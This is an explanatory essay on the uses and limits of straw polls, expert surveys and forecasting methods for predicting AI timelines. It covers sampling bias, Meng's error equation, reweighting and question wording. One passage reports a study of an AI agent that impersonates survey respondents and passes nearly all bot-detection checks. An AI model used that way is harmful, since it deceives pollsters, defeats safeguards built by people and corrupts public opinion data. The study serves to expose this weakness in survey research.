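# What informal straw polls and online votes can and cannot tell forecasters about AI

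## What is a straw poll, and what could it tell a forecaster?

A straw poll is a vote open to anyone who comes across it, with no attempt to draw a representative sample. The name probably comes from tossing up a straw to see which way the wind blows. Most straw polls now run online, where somebody posts a question on a forum or social media account and people who see it can vote. Many are about artificial intelligence (AI), especially AI timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach some stated level. Forecasters, who try to put dates or probabilities on future events, see these polls alongside expert surveys, forecasting websites and betting markets, and have to decide how much weight to give each.

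A typical straw poll, *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, ran in 2025 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion board for people who try to work out how to do the most good. Voters gave the year by which AI will be able to do the intellectual tasks that human experts do, which the organiser treated as artificial general intelligence, or AGI. They also gave the year of "the singularity", loosely a point of explosive growth beyond which nobody can predict, and the year by which the world will "get crazy". The organiser let voters decide what "crazy" meant, but suggested, among other things, unemployment above 20% in most countries. Voters answered each question on a line of 21 positions, which ran year by year from 2026 to 2030, then in wider steps to 2300, with 2050 in the middle, and ended with "later" and "never".

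### What the voters' years mean

The organiser asked for each voter's median year, the year by which they think AGI has a 50% chance of having arrived. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance by 2028, 30% by 2031, 50% by 2035 and 75% by 2050 has a median year of 2035. Someone who thinks AGI will probably never arrive has no median year, so the right vote for them is "never".

The organiser then took a second median, this time across the voters, by putting all the votes in order and finding the middle. An average would not have worked, because "never" is not a number. The results were 2035 for AGI, 2038.5 for the singularity and 2035 for "crazy". The line had no position for 2038.5, so that figure must be the midpoint of the two middle votes, which must have fallen on 2037 and 2040.

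About 15% of the voters put AGI at 2030 or sooner, but that doesn't mean the group gave AGI by 2030 a 15% chance. If every voter had picked 2035 while giving AGI by 2030 a 20% chance, nobody would have voted for 2030 or sooner, yet the group's probability would have been 20%.

Subtracting one median from another can also mislead. When the organiser compared medians, voters expected "crazy" about one year after AGI, but matching each voter's two answers gave about three years. For example, three hypothetical voters might expect AGI in 2030, 2035 and 2045, and "crazy" in 2034, 2038 and 2035 respectively. Both medians are 2035, so the difference between them is zero, but the individual gaps are four, three and minus ten years, with a median of three.

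The forum's display confused even participants. It labelled each vote by its distance from the middle of the line, so a vote for 2029, seven of the ten steps from 2050 toward 2026, appeared as "70% 2026". The voter had meant a 50% chance by 2029. Another commenter could not answer, so they drew years at random, getting 2158 and then 2083, and asked what method would do better. The same person was quite sure that AGI had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of arriving by 2035, but could not record that belief because the poll asked only for a year.

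### Other ways of collecting opinions

Straw polls are the cheapest of several methods, which differ in who answers, what question they answer, and whether they gain anything by being right.

| Method | Who takes part | What they answer | Is accuracy rewarded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw poll | Whoever comes across it and cares to vote | Usually one or a few quick questions | No |
| Probability-sample survey | People drawn so that every member of a population, such as US adults, had a known chance of selection | A fixed list of questions, mostly about opinions | No |
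| Expert survey | Invited specialists, such as authors at AI conferences, who choose to reply | Dates, probabilities, attitudes | Rarely |
| Repeated panel | The same group, round after round | The same or similar questions, so that changes show | Rarely; any payment is usually for taking part |
| Forecasting tournament | Entrants, often including people with a strong forecasting record | Probabilities of events that the organisers can later check | Yes, with scores and often prizes |
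| Crowd forecasting site | Registered users, who choose their questions | Probabilities or dates, which they can revise as news comes in | Yes, with points and rankings, sometimes money |
| Prediction market | Traders | Whether to buy or sell a contract that pays if an event happens; its price is a rough probability | Yes, traders win or lose real or play money |

The best-known expert survey on AI is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts has run among conference authors since 2016. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, begun in 2025, repeatedly surveys experts, the public and superforecasters, who are people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Superforecasters also took part in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Metaculus is the crowd forecasting site that people writing about AI timelines quote most.

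Forecasts made by different methods differ widely. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, put the central estimates of prediction markets, and of models that extrapolate computing power, in the 2030s. The 2023 round of ESPAI gave 2047. These estimates are not directly comparable, because ESPAI asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Sarma and colleagues think differences in definition explain some of the disagreement among forecasts, though a good deal remains when people agree on the definition.

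### Wanting, expecting and seeing

A vote can measure what people want, what they expect, or what they have seen for themselves. Only expectations and observations are relevant to a forecast, but headlines about AI mix all three.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, October 2026) reported that 64% of US adults think AI is developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported that about eight in ten want the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* similarly reported that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, polls a random sample of households, so its figures describe the country far better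 than a forum vote would. But they are almost no help in predicting when AGI will arrive, because people who expect it in 2028 and people who expect it in 2060 can both answer "too fast", and an enthusiast who expects it in 2028 may well answer "too slow".

Experts' preferences about AI are not forecasts. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November on a survey of AI researchers, more than half of whom favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. Some of them may think something dangerous is close. Others may want a slowdown because they worry about jobs, or because they believe there is still plenty of time to arrange one, and the percentage does not separate these groups.

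A University College London survey of 4,260 AI researchers in summer 2024 found four in ten against developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% in favour (Tech Brew, 2025). We can't tell from these figures whether opposition grew from four in ten to more than half in two years, because a person can reject "as quickly as possible" without wanting anything slowed down. In the 2024 survey, 54% also saw more benefits than risks in AI, so a fair number of people must have combined optimism with doubts about speed. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), the paper on that survey, describes its aim as learning researchers' attitudes and contrasts this with asking experts for predictions.

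Preferences matter to a forecaster whose question is political, such as whether Congress will pass a law to slow AI down. If the question is what AI will be able to do by 2030, preferences can matter only through their effect on such laws.

An expectation is already a forecast, so a forecaster can weigh it directly against other forecasts. How much weight it deserves depends on what the people who hold it know and how well they forecast. An observation describes the present, and the forecaster has to work out what it implies about the future. The people who report it need to see their own work clearly, but they don't need to be good at prediction.

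*Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study by Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), collected both expectations and observations. In its survey, 98% of scientists thought AI would speed up discovery in their field. The survey had 250 respondents, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), and asked them to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI. The 98% includes anyone who expected a speed-up, whether of a month or nine years. For observations, the study used more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists had sent to ChatGPT, which are better evidence than memory. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages, and scientists came back to check, clarify or revise the answer after about a third of their requests. These messages give a more modest picture than the survey.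 If experiments or equipment set the pace in a field, faster reading and writing may do little for its rate of discovery, as Liao and colleagues note.

Some documents combine wishes, expectations and observations. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of AI companies, asks the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. It also states that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and signers added remarks on what they had seen. Stephanie Chan, after a decade in the field, wrote of being surprised every few months by the speed of progress despite repeatedly revising predictions. A forecaster can use remarks like that one. The number of signatures is harder to use because the list doesn't record refusals, so it can't show what share of people agreed.

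A poll can also tie expectations to events that people will later be able to observe. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to question eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. One question asked, roughly, how likely AI progress is to speed up more than threefold if AI first matches top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. A forecaster can't use the answer until that condition is met, but can then apply it immediately. With only 18 respondents, though, two or three people with unusual opinions can move the average a long way.

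### Why averaging can help

Most people who vote on AI timelines have no special skill at prediction, but the average of their guesses can be much more accurate than a typical guess. When some voters guess too early and others too late, their errors offset each other in the average.

Suppose five voters guess that AGI will arrive in 2029, 2032, 2035, 2041 and 2045, and it arrives in 2036. Their guesses miss by 7, 4, 1, 5 and 9 years, an average of 5.2. The mean guess, 2036.4, misses by less than half a year.

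For any set of guesses, the following holds exactly:

(error of the average)² = average of the squared errors − variance of the guesses

Here the squared errors average 34.4, and the variance, a measure of how widely the guesses spread, is 34.24. The difference is 0.16, which is the square of the average guess's error, 0.4. The squared error of the average guess always equals the voters' average squared error minus the variance, so by this measure the average guess can never do worse than the voters do on average.

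Two conditions must hold for the average to come near the truth. One is that the errors do not all lean the same way. If each of the five guesses were six years later (2035, 2038, 2041, 2047 and 2051), the voters would disagree exactly as much as before, but their squared errors would average 75.2 and the mean, 2042.4, would be 6.4 years too late. Adding a thousand voters with the same lean would not bring the mean any closer.

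The organiser of the forum poll suspected such a lean, reasoning that people who work on AI were probably more likely to vote and probably expect AGI sooner, so the community as a whole would have given later dates. The next section covers how far a gap between voters and members can shift a result. Better sampling of the forum would not show whether its members as a whole expect AGI too early or too late.

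The other condition is that voters must not copy one another. If individual guesses typically miss by 8 years and the errors are independent, the average of *n* guesses typically misses by 8/√*n* years. That is 4 years for four voters and 1 year for 64. But if 60 of the 64 voters copy the other four, 15 to each, the average still misses by about 4 years, and the tally of 64 makes it look far more reliable than it is. On the Effective Altruism Forum, users could see one another's votes by hovering over the line, which made copying possible. A later section covers how strongly visible votes influence other voters.

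### Probabilities and the Brier score

A probability forecast gives the chance that a specified event will happen by a specified date, such as an 80% chance that an AI system will pass a certain test by the end of the year. This format would have suited the commenter who could not name a median year but had a firm view about 2035. Probability forecasts can also be scored, usually with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes. An event that happens counts as 1 and one that does not counts as 0, so lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not.

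Tournament organizers like this score because forecasters do best by stating what they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event is 70% likely. Saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 100% gives 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, which is worse. In a straw poll, a voter loses nothing by exaggerating to make a point.

The score also shows a weakness in asking only for a median year. A voter who names 2035 has in effect put a 50% chance on AGI by the end of that year. When the date comes, that forecast scores 0.25 whether or not AGI has arrived. To tell a good timeline from a bad one, forecasters need probabilities for several dates. They also need resolved questions, meaning questions whose outcomes have been decided by stated criteria. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting.

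## Who answers, and how far does that shift the result?

In 1936 the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, mailed about ten million postcard ballots for that year's presidential election, and nearly 2.4 million people sent theirs back. Of these, 54% chose the Republican Alf Landon and 41% chose President Franklin Roosevelt. Roosevelt then won 61% of the vote, and Landon took 8 of the 531 electoral votes. The magazine had correctly predicted every presidential election from 1916 to 1932, and it went out of business within two years of the 1936 poll.

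The Literary Digest's editors had some warning that their returns could be skewed. In 1932 they noticed that too few Democrats in Massachusetts and Rhode Island were returning ballots, and they overruled their own count there. In 1936 they again thought the Republican share in both states was too high, but they still expected Landon to carry them. They published the final count in *Landon, 1,293,669; Roosevelt, 972,897* (1936), which described the figures as "neither weighted, adjusted, nor interpreted".

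Pollsters such as George Gallup, who were selling a rival method, blamed the mailing list. The magazine took most of its names from telephone directories and car registrations, and in the Depression people with phones and cars were richer and more Republican than other voters. Textbooks still repeat this explanation. Lusinchi (2012), in *"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, tested it with a Gallup survey from May 1937, in which interviewers asked people how they had voted and whether they had received and returned a *Digest* ballot. Among phone and car owners, 54% had voted for Roosevelt. Among people who received ballots, Roosevelt led Landon by 56.6% to 43.4%, so the magazine would have named the right winner if everyone had replied. But about 31% of Landon's supporters returned their ballots, against 18% of Roosevelt's.

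The *Digest* put Roosevelt at 42.9% of the votes for the two main candidates, but he won 62.5%, an error of 19.6 points. Lusinchi attributes 5.9 points to the mailing list and 13.7 to non-response bias, the error that arises because some people invited do not answer. This split is rough because 64% of those in the 1937 survey who had received a ballot claimed to have returned it, when the true rate was 24%, so Lusinchi had to correct the data with assumptions about the people who had not replied. An earlier analysis of the same survey by the political scientist Peverill Squire attributed 11 points to the list and 7 to non-response. Like Lusinchi, Squire found that the poll would have pointed to Roosevelt if everyone who received a ballot had returned it.

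The number of ballots did not make the forecast more accurate. According to DePaul University's *Forecasting the 1936 Presidential Election*, Gallup predicted the *Digest*'s result to within a point by surveying only 3,000 people. Another 2.4 million postcards from the same kind of respondent only gave the magazine a more precise estimate of how that group would vote, and the group did not represent the electorate.

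### An equation for the error

Xiao-Li Meng, a statistician at Harvard, worked out exactly how much damage a given pattern of answering does. The result appears in Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*:

error of the average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here *f* is the share of the population that answered, and σ is the standard deviation of opinions across the whole population, a measure of how widely they vary. ρ is the correlation between whether people answered and what they think. To calculate it, one would assign each member of the population a 1 if they answered and a 0 if they did not, then correlate these numbers with everyone's opinions, including those of people who did not answer.

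To derive the equation, we multiply each person's answer by their 1 or 0, average over the whole population, and divide by *f*, which gives the average among people who answered. Subtracting the population's average leaves the covariance between answering and the answer, divided by *f*. A covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations, and a variable that equals 1 for a share *f* of people and 0 for the rest has a standard deviation of √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Dividing that standard deviation by *f* gives the equation's middle term. Because the derivation uses only algebra, the equation holds for any sample, however people came to be in it, as long as they report their opinions correctly.

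Take an online community of 100,000 people, 2,000 of whom vote on when AGI will arrive. Then *f* is 0.02 and the middle term is √(0.98/0.02) = 7. If the members' dates have a standard deviation of 12 years and the correlation is 0.05, the average is off by

0.05 × 7 × 12 = 4.2 years.

A random sample of *n* people typically misses by 12/√*n* years, which is about 4.2 when *n* is 8. The 2,000 votes therefore have an effective sample size of about 8, meaning they carry about as much information as 8 randomly chosen answers. The general formula for effective sample size is *f*/(1 − *f*) divided by ρ². Someone who treated the 2,000 votes as a random sample would report a margin of error of about half a year, even though the estimate is off by more than four years. Meng calls this the big data paradox, because the margin of error shrinks as votes come in but the actual error does not.

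When only 2% of people vote, it takes quite a strong pattern of behaviour to produce a correlation of even 0.05. If half the members expect AGI 12 years before the community's average date and the other half 12 years after it, a correlation of that size requires 2.7% of the early half to vote and only 1.3% of the late half, which gives 1,350 votes from the early half and 650 from the late half. The early half is then about twice as likely to vote, a slightly larger imbalance than in 1936, when Landon's supporters were 1.7 times as likely to reply as Roosevelt's.

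This ratio is also why extra voters with the same lean don't help. If 200 members had voted, 135 from the early half and 65 from the late half, the average would still have been 4.2 years too early, and it would be the same with 20,000 voters in those proportions. More votes reduce the error only if the additional voters are more evenly split than the first ones, which can happen when reminders or payments bring in people who do not care much about the subject.

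The same arithmetic applies to real polls:

| Poll | Answers | Share of population | Size of correlation | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community in the example | 2,000 | 2% | 0.05 | 8 |
| Meng's illustration with half of eligible US voters | 115 million | 50% | 0.05 | 400 |
| Meng's illustration with 1% of eligible US voters, using the correlation for Trump support in a 2016 survey | 2.3 million | 1% | 0.005 | 400 |
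| Texas sample in a 2024 survey | 4,222 | 0.04% | about 0.004 | 19 |
| Wyoming sample in the same survey | 88 | 0.03% | about 0.004 | 17 |

The Texas and Wyoming figures come from *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026), which analyses the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 American adults conducted around the 2024 election. Chooi compared each state's sample with the votes cast there for Donald Trump. The state samples ranged from 85 people to 4,222, but each estimated Trump's support only about as accurately as a random sample of 12 to 22 people would have. Trump voters were underrepresented even though the survey's organisers had matched respondents to the adult population on traits such as gender and race.

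Who answers a survey can also shift results on subjects other than candidates. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) reports that two 2021 surveys gave figures above the official record for how many Indian adults had received a first COVID-19 vaccine dose. The survey with about 25,000 respondents was further off than the one with about 2,700, which had a designed sample.

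### What the equation means for a poll on AI timelines

Nobody can calculate ρ from the votes alone, because they come only from people who answered. Election pollsters learn the correlation once the ballots are counted, but a forum has no later count that reveals its members' true average date.

With some emails, a poll's organiser could instead survey fifty members of the community drawn at random, reminding them until nearly all had replied. If the standard deviation is again 12 years, their average would typically be within 1.7 years of the community's, which is a better estimate than the 2,000 volunteers gave in the example.

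Without such a check, a forecaster can at least ask how lopsided the voting would have to be to change the conclusion. In the Effective Altruism Forum poll, where the organiser suspected a lean toward early dates, about 15% of voters expected AGI by 2030 and about half by 2035. If members expecting AGI by 2030 were twice as likely to vote as everyone else, they made up about 8% of the community. If members expecting it by 2035 were twice as likely to vote, they made up only about a third, and the community's median was later than 2035. The ratio of two is a guess, but the ratio of 1.7 from 1936 suggests that it's not outlandish for a subject that some people feel strongly about.

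*Big data, big problems* (2021), a response to critics of large online health surveys, objects that the equation's correlation captures only errors in who answers. Some people on the forum, for example, may also have misread the scale. The paper adds that the correlation doesn't show whether a survey can track trends. A poll that is four years too early every time can still show members' dates moving, provided the same sort of people keep voting. For someone watching whether opinion has shifted since last year, a steady bias does little harm, but a link from a popular newsletter that brings in new voters could do a lot.

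### Who goes into AI, and whose predictions get published

Selection can happen before anyone sees a poll. People who think human-level AI is achievable soon have more reason to make a career of it, so a survey of the field may consist largely of optimists even if everyone replies. If half of a group of equally well-informed students expect human-level AI in 2040 and the other half expect it in 2080, their average is 2060. If the optimists are three times as likely to go into AI, the average among those who do is 2050, even though they are no better informed than the rest.

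AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* looked for this effect in a collection of past predictions assembled for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI. The median person working on general AI gave a date about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside that subfield. People outside AI gave even later dates, though the collection included few of them.

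The collection long predates today's AI systems and is small, with 13 statements since 2000 from researchers in general AI and 16 from other AI researchers. AI Impacts acknowledged that people working on general AI might have given earlier dates because they knew more. It treated the two-decade gap as roughly the most that selection could explain, and concluded that experts' predictions were probably too early.

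Later surveys have weakened that conclusion enough that forecasters should no longer routinely add twenty years to an AI researcher's date. Conference authors surveyed by AI Impacts in 2022 gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060, and those surveyed a year later gave 2047. If the researchers had mainly been too optimistic, we would expect experience to have moved the date later. The mechanism is still plausible, and it still matters when a poll draws on a narrow group, such as the staff of AI companies. But a group's early dates can reflect selection, knowledge or both, and forecasters can't tell which from the gap between two groups. The track records in a later section are better evidence.

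Publication also filters predictions. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why early dates reach the public more often than late ones. Someone who expects human-level AI within ten years has an urgent reason to write a book about it, and publishers have a reason to want the book. Authors writing about the world in 2050 will mention human-level AI if they expect it before then, but may not think to if they expect it in 2070.

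People who collect predictions can introduce the same bias. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet on whether, by 2029, a computer would pass the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can pass for human in conversation. The MIRI collection listed a prediction for Kurzweil, who thought one would, but none for Kapor, who thought the opposite. In another case, researchers had asked a group whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never. The collection listed the "within 70 years" answers as predictions of 70 years and dropped the others, so the year chosen for the question largely determined the result.

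AI Impacts estimated, very roughly, that public statements gave median dates less than a decade earlier than surveys did. It expected surveys to be less skewed by who answers, because people usually agree to take part before they see the questions and because answering takes little effort. Voting in a straw poll also takes little effort, but voters see the question before deciding whether to answer, so their opinions can affect whether they take part. I expect the skew in straw polls to fall somewhere between the other two, though AI Impacts did not measure it.

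### The survey that 85% of researchers did not answer

The 2023 round of ESPAI is the best-documented attempt to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they take part. As Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, they listed everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues, about 21,800 people, and found email addresses for 20,066. About 1,600 addresses failed. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 (15%) answered. The team offered each person $50, after finding in a pilot that payment substantially raised the response rate, and sent up to five reminders. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk.

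Critics have objected that a 15% response rate is too low. The people who replied may have been the ones most excited or most worried about AI, in which case the survey's best-known results, such as the median 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, would describe those people rather than the field. The objection can't be answered without assumptions about the 85% who did not reply. Of the respondents, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among all the invited researchers, the share could be anywhere from 9%, if no non-respondent would have done the same, to 94%, if all of them would have.

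Katja Grace, who has led the survey since 2016, replied in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so hardly anyone quit in protest at the questions. Another 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction came up only on the third. About 10% of respondents had taken a particular interest in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so committed AI safety researchers made up at most roughly that share. Her strongest evidence is that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the subject gave the same median risk, 5%, as everyone else.

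Grace also looked up details of people who had not replied. Women answered at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, but they were about a tenth of the population. Even if their dates for HLMI differed from men's by ten years, weighting them by their share of the population would move the average date by about four months. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates answered at 84% of the average rate. They expected HLMI sooner and thought the risks were higher, so weighting them the same way would make the survey's dates earlier and its risk estimates higher.

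This evidence refutes the claim that AI safety enthusiasts produced the 5% figure, but it is weaker against a milder, more general tilt in who responded. If researchers who saw at least a 5% risk were 1.4 times as likely to answer as the others, the 58% among respondents would correspond to 50% among all those invited, and any stronger tilt would push the field's median below 5%. Even respondents who had barely thought about the subject had agreed to take a survey about the future of AI. Researchers who consider such forecasts worthless may have stayed away, and there is no way to tell from the responses how many did. In 2024 the team asked people who declined the survey for their reasons. Only twelve replied, and two of them mentioned disliking the likely consequences of the research.

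Grace's test also concerns extinction risk, and forecasters are more likely to want dates. The main evidence on dates is the comparison of demographic groups, which suggests slightly earlier dates, if anything. Grace suggests paying some researchers much more than $50 to see whether the extra respondents answer differently, which would directly test for non-response bias on both questions. Until someone does this, ESPAI deserves much more trust than a straw poll as a picture of what AI researchers think. The University College London survey in the previous section had a 4% response rate. Changes in wording, covered in the next section, moved ESPAI's dates by far more than any plausible non-response bias would.

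### What reweighting can repair

Pollsters who know how their respondents differ from the population can give more weight to underrepresented groups. For example, AI workers might make up 20% of a forum's members but cast 60% of the votes in a poll. If their average date is 2032 and everyone else's is 2042, the raw average is 2036. Weighting each group by its share of the membership gives 2040.

The best-known success is *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls* (Wang, Rothschild, Goel and Gelman, 2015), which used answers from some 350,000 Xbox users before the 2012 US presidential election. About 93% were men, and 65% were under 30, compared with 19% of the electorate. The raw answers pointed to an easy win for Mitt Romney, who lost. The researchers sorted people into 176,256 types by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. Most types had few respondents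 or none, so they used a statistical model to estimate each type's answers partly from those of similar types, then weighted each type by its share of the electorate. Their final estimate of Barack Obama's share of the vote was within about a percentage point of the result.

The same idea would have corrected only part of the *Digest*'s error. The postcards also asked how people had voted in 1932, and an exercise from Runestone Academy, an online textbook publisher, uses those answers to reweight the poll. Roosevelt's share rises from 42.9% to 49.7%, and he narrowly wins the electoral college with 276 votes. His actual share was 62%, so about two-thirds of the error remains.

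Weighting works if, within each group, the people who answered resemble those who did not. The Xbox users came close to meeting this condition once the researchers accounted for party and past vote. In 1936, people who had voted for Roosevelt in 1932 but then turned against his New Deal economic programme were presumably keener to return a postcard than those who had stayed loyal. Lusinchi found Landon's supporters more likely to reply in nearly every group, whether or not they owned a car or a phone. When people answer because of the opinion being measured, weighting by age or occupation does not remove the bias.

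Another remedy is to correct a poll using the error in an earlier one. Chooi applied the correlations from the 2016 election to the 2024 survey and cut the typical error in Trump's state-level share from 13 points to 5. This worked because Trump's voters were about as reluctant to answer in both years. Correcting for the 1932 error would have barely changed the *Digest*'s 1936 result. Chance, Kerr and Palmer, in *Taking the Next Step in Exploring the Literary Digest 1936 Poll*, found that the magazine had overstated the Republican share by an average of 4.9 points per state in 1924, 7.3 in 1928, 0.3 in 1932 and 17.4 in 1936.

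Polls on AI timelines are harder to correct than any of these. An organiser can weight responses by occupation or age if the forum has that data on its members. But the most useful information in election polls is how people voted last time, because official results show what the totals should be. There is no official count of what AI researchers or forum members believed about AGI four years ago.

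### Bogus respondents and AI-written answers

All of this assumes that the answers come from real people answering sincerely. Opt-in panels, whose members sign up to take surveys for small payments, attract some who click through at random or lie about themselves to qualify. *Online Opt-In Polls Can Produce Misleading Results* (Mercer, Kennedy and Keeter, Pew Research Center, 2024) describes a survey in which 12% of respondents under 30 claimed a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, although the true figure is practically zero.

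Careless answers distort rare opinions most. If 3% of people who answer seriously expect AI to take their job within a year, and a tenth of all respondents click "yes" or "no" at random, the poll will show 7.7%, more than double the real figure. If the real figure were 50%, the random clicks would not change it. A surprising minority in an opt-in poll on AI is therefore more suspect than an even split.

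Survey companies used to catch many of these people with trick questions. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that answers surveys as an invented person. The agent passed 99.8% of such checks, and each answer cost about five cents to produce, far less than a panel pays a human respondent. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake answers would have been enough to change which candidate led in seven national polls before the 2024 election. So few would have been enough because the race was close, and a one-point lead in a poll of 1,500 people is 15 people.

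Median dates are somewhat harder to shift, but a small number of fake votes can still move the median of a small straw poll. If 200 people vote and only ten votes lie between 2033 and the median of 2035, 20 fake votes for early years are enough to move the median to 2033. Reweighting doesn't help, because whoever submits the fake votes can also make up each voter's age, job and past vote. The remaining protection is to control who can vote. ESPAI emailed each invitation to a named author, and a forum can restrict voting to accounts with a history, but a public vote on social media usually has neither safeguard.

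## How much does the wording of the question change the answer?

Even if every voter is genuine, answers honestly and belongs to the group the forecaster cares about, the result still depends on how the organiser phrased the question. ESPAI shows how much, because its organisers wrote several versions of their questions and assigned them at random. Large random groups hold much the same opinions on average, so a big gap between their answers has to come from the questions.

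### Tasks or occupations

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 researchers when machines would reach high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is defined by tasks. They asked 774 researchers about full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. They told both groups to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is essential.

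The forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116. This 69-year gap is odd because an occupation seems to be a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should also be able to do every job. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than sixty years. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* that the two dates make no sense together, and thought researchers were reasoning more clearly about the earlier one.

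Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Someone who fears that a war will halt research could therefore give FAOL a later date. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives figures that allow a rough check. Under the survey's original method, the chance of HLMI is 20% by 2031 and 80% by 2110. If everyone also saw a 3 in 8 chance of a disruption that stopped progress for good, the 80% chance by 2110 would fall to 50%, which would put the 50% date for FAOL around 2110, close to the actual result. But fear of disruption can't be the whole explanation, because the 20% chance by 2031 would fall only to 12.5%, and the FAOL forecast did not reach even 10% until 2037.

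Question order may also matter. Before giving a date for FAOL, people estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. That may have made them think mostly about the hardest cases. The largest group of answers, 91, named computing and mathematical jobs, which are close to the respondents' own. Grace and colleagues also thought people might picture physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks", or might answer about adoption despite the instructions.

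Definitions can change again when other people report the results. Sarma and colleagues cite the 69-year gap as a warning about surveys, but they describe HLMI as the ability to carry out most human professions as well as a typical human. That is much easier to achieve than the survey's definition, which requires doing every task better and more cheaply. If researchers had been asked about the easier version, a long wait between the two milestones would not be surprising.

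A forecaster tracking changes over time should compare answers to the same question. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date moved 48 years earlier, from 2164. Comparing the 2022 FAOL date with the 2023 HLMI date would give a shift of 117 years. The organisers have kept the different wordings from round to round, which makes proper comparisons possible. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the results of the 2024 round.

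### Asking for a year or for a probability

ESPAI also varied the form of the answer. Half the respondents estimated the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the probability that it would be feasible within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years.

The difference appears even in the raw answers about HLMI, which Adamczewski tabulates. People asked for a year put the 50% point 20 years away, at the median. People asked for the probability of HLMI within 20 years gave a median of 30%, and the median did not reach 50% until 40 years. After statistical processing, Grace and colleagues got 17 years (2040) for the first group and 34 years (2057) for the second. The headline date of 2047 comes from giving both groups equal weight.

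The same effect appeared in 2016 and 2022, but nobody knows which form is more accurate. The numbers in a question may influence the answer, for instance if a list that runs to 40 years ahead makes 40 years seem a natural timescale, though the survey did not test this. The Effective Altruism Forum poll asked for a year, the form that produced earlier dates in ESPAI. A poll that asks "How likely is AGI by 2035?" uses the form that produced later ones.

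The effect does not appear for every topic. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system would be able to have experiences, such as seeing or feeling pain. They also randomised whether the question asked for years or probabilities, but after fitting curves to the answers, they found no significant difference between the two forms of the question.

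Their survey did show a problem with asking for years, because nobody could answer "never". Half the US adults put the chance of AI never having experiences at 25% or more. Someone who believes that can't truthfully name a year by which the chance of AI having experiences reaches 90%, but the form required one, and the public's median answer was 2075. Those who were given dates instead put the chance at 60% by 2100, which fits much better with a 25% chance of never.

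### From three answers to a headline year

The ESPAI organisers calculated the 2047 date from respondents' answers, and no respondent gave that date themselves. The organisers turned each person's three answers into a smooth curve showing the probability of HLMI rising over time. They then averaged the curves at each year and found where the average crossed 50%.

The curve fitted to each person's three answers was a gamma distribution, which has only two adjustable numbers, so it can match two of the answers but usually not all three. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cut the chance of it taking longer from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5,000.

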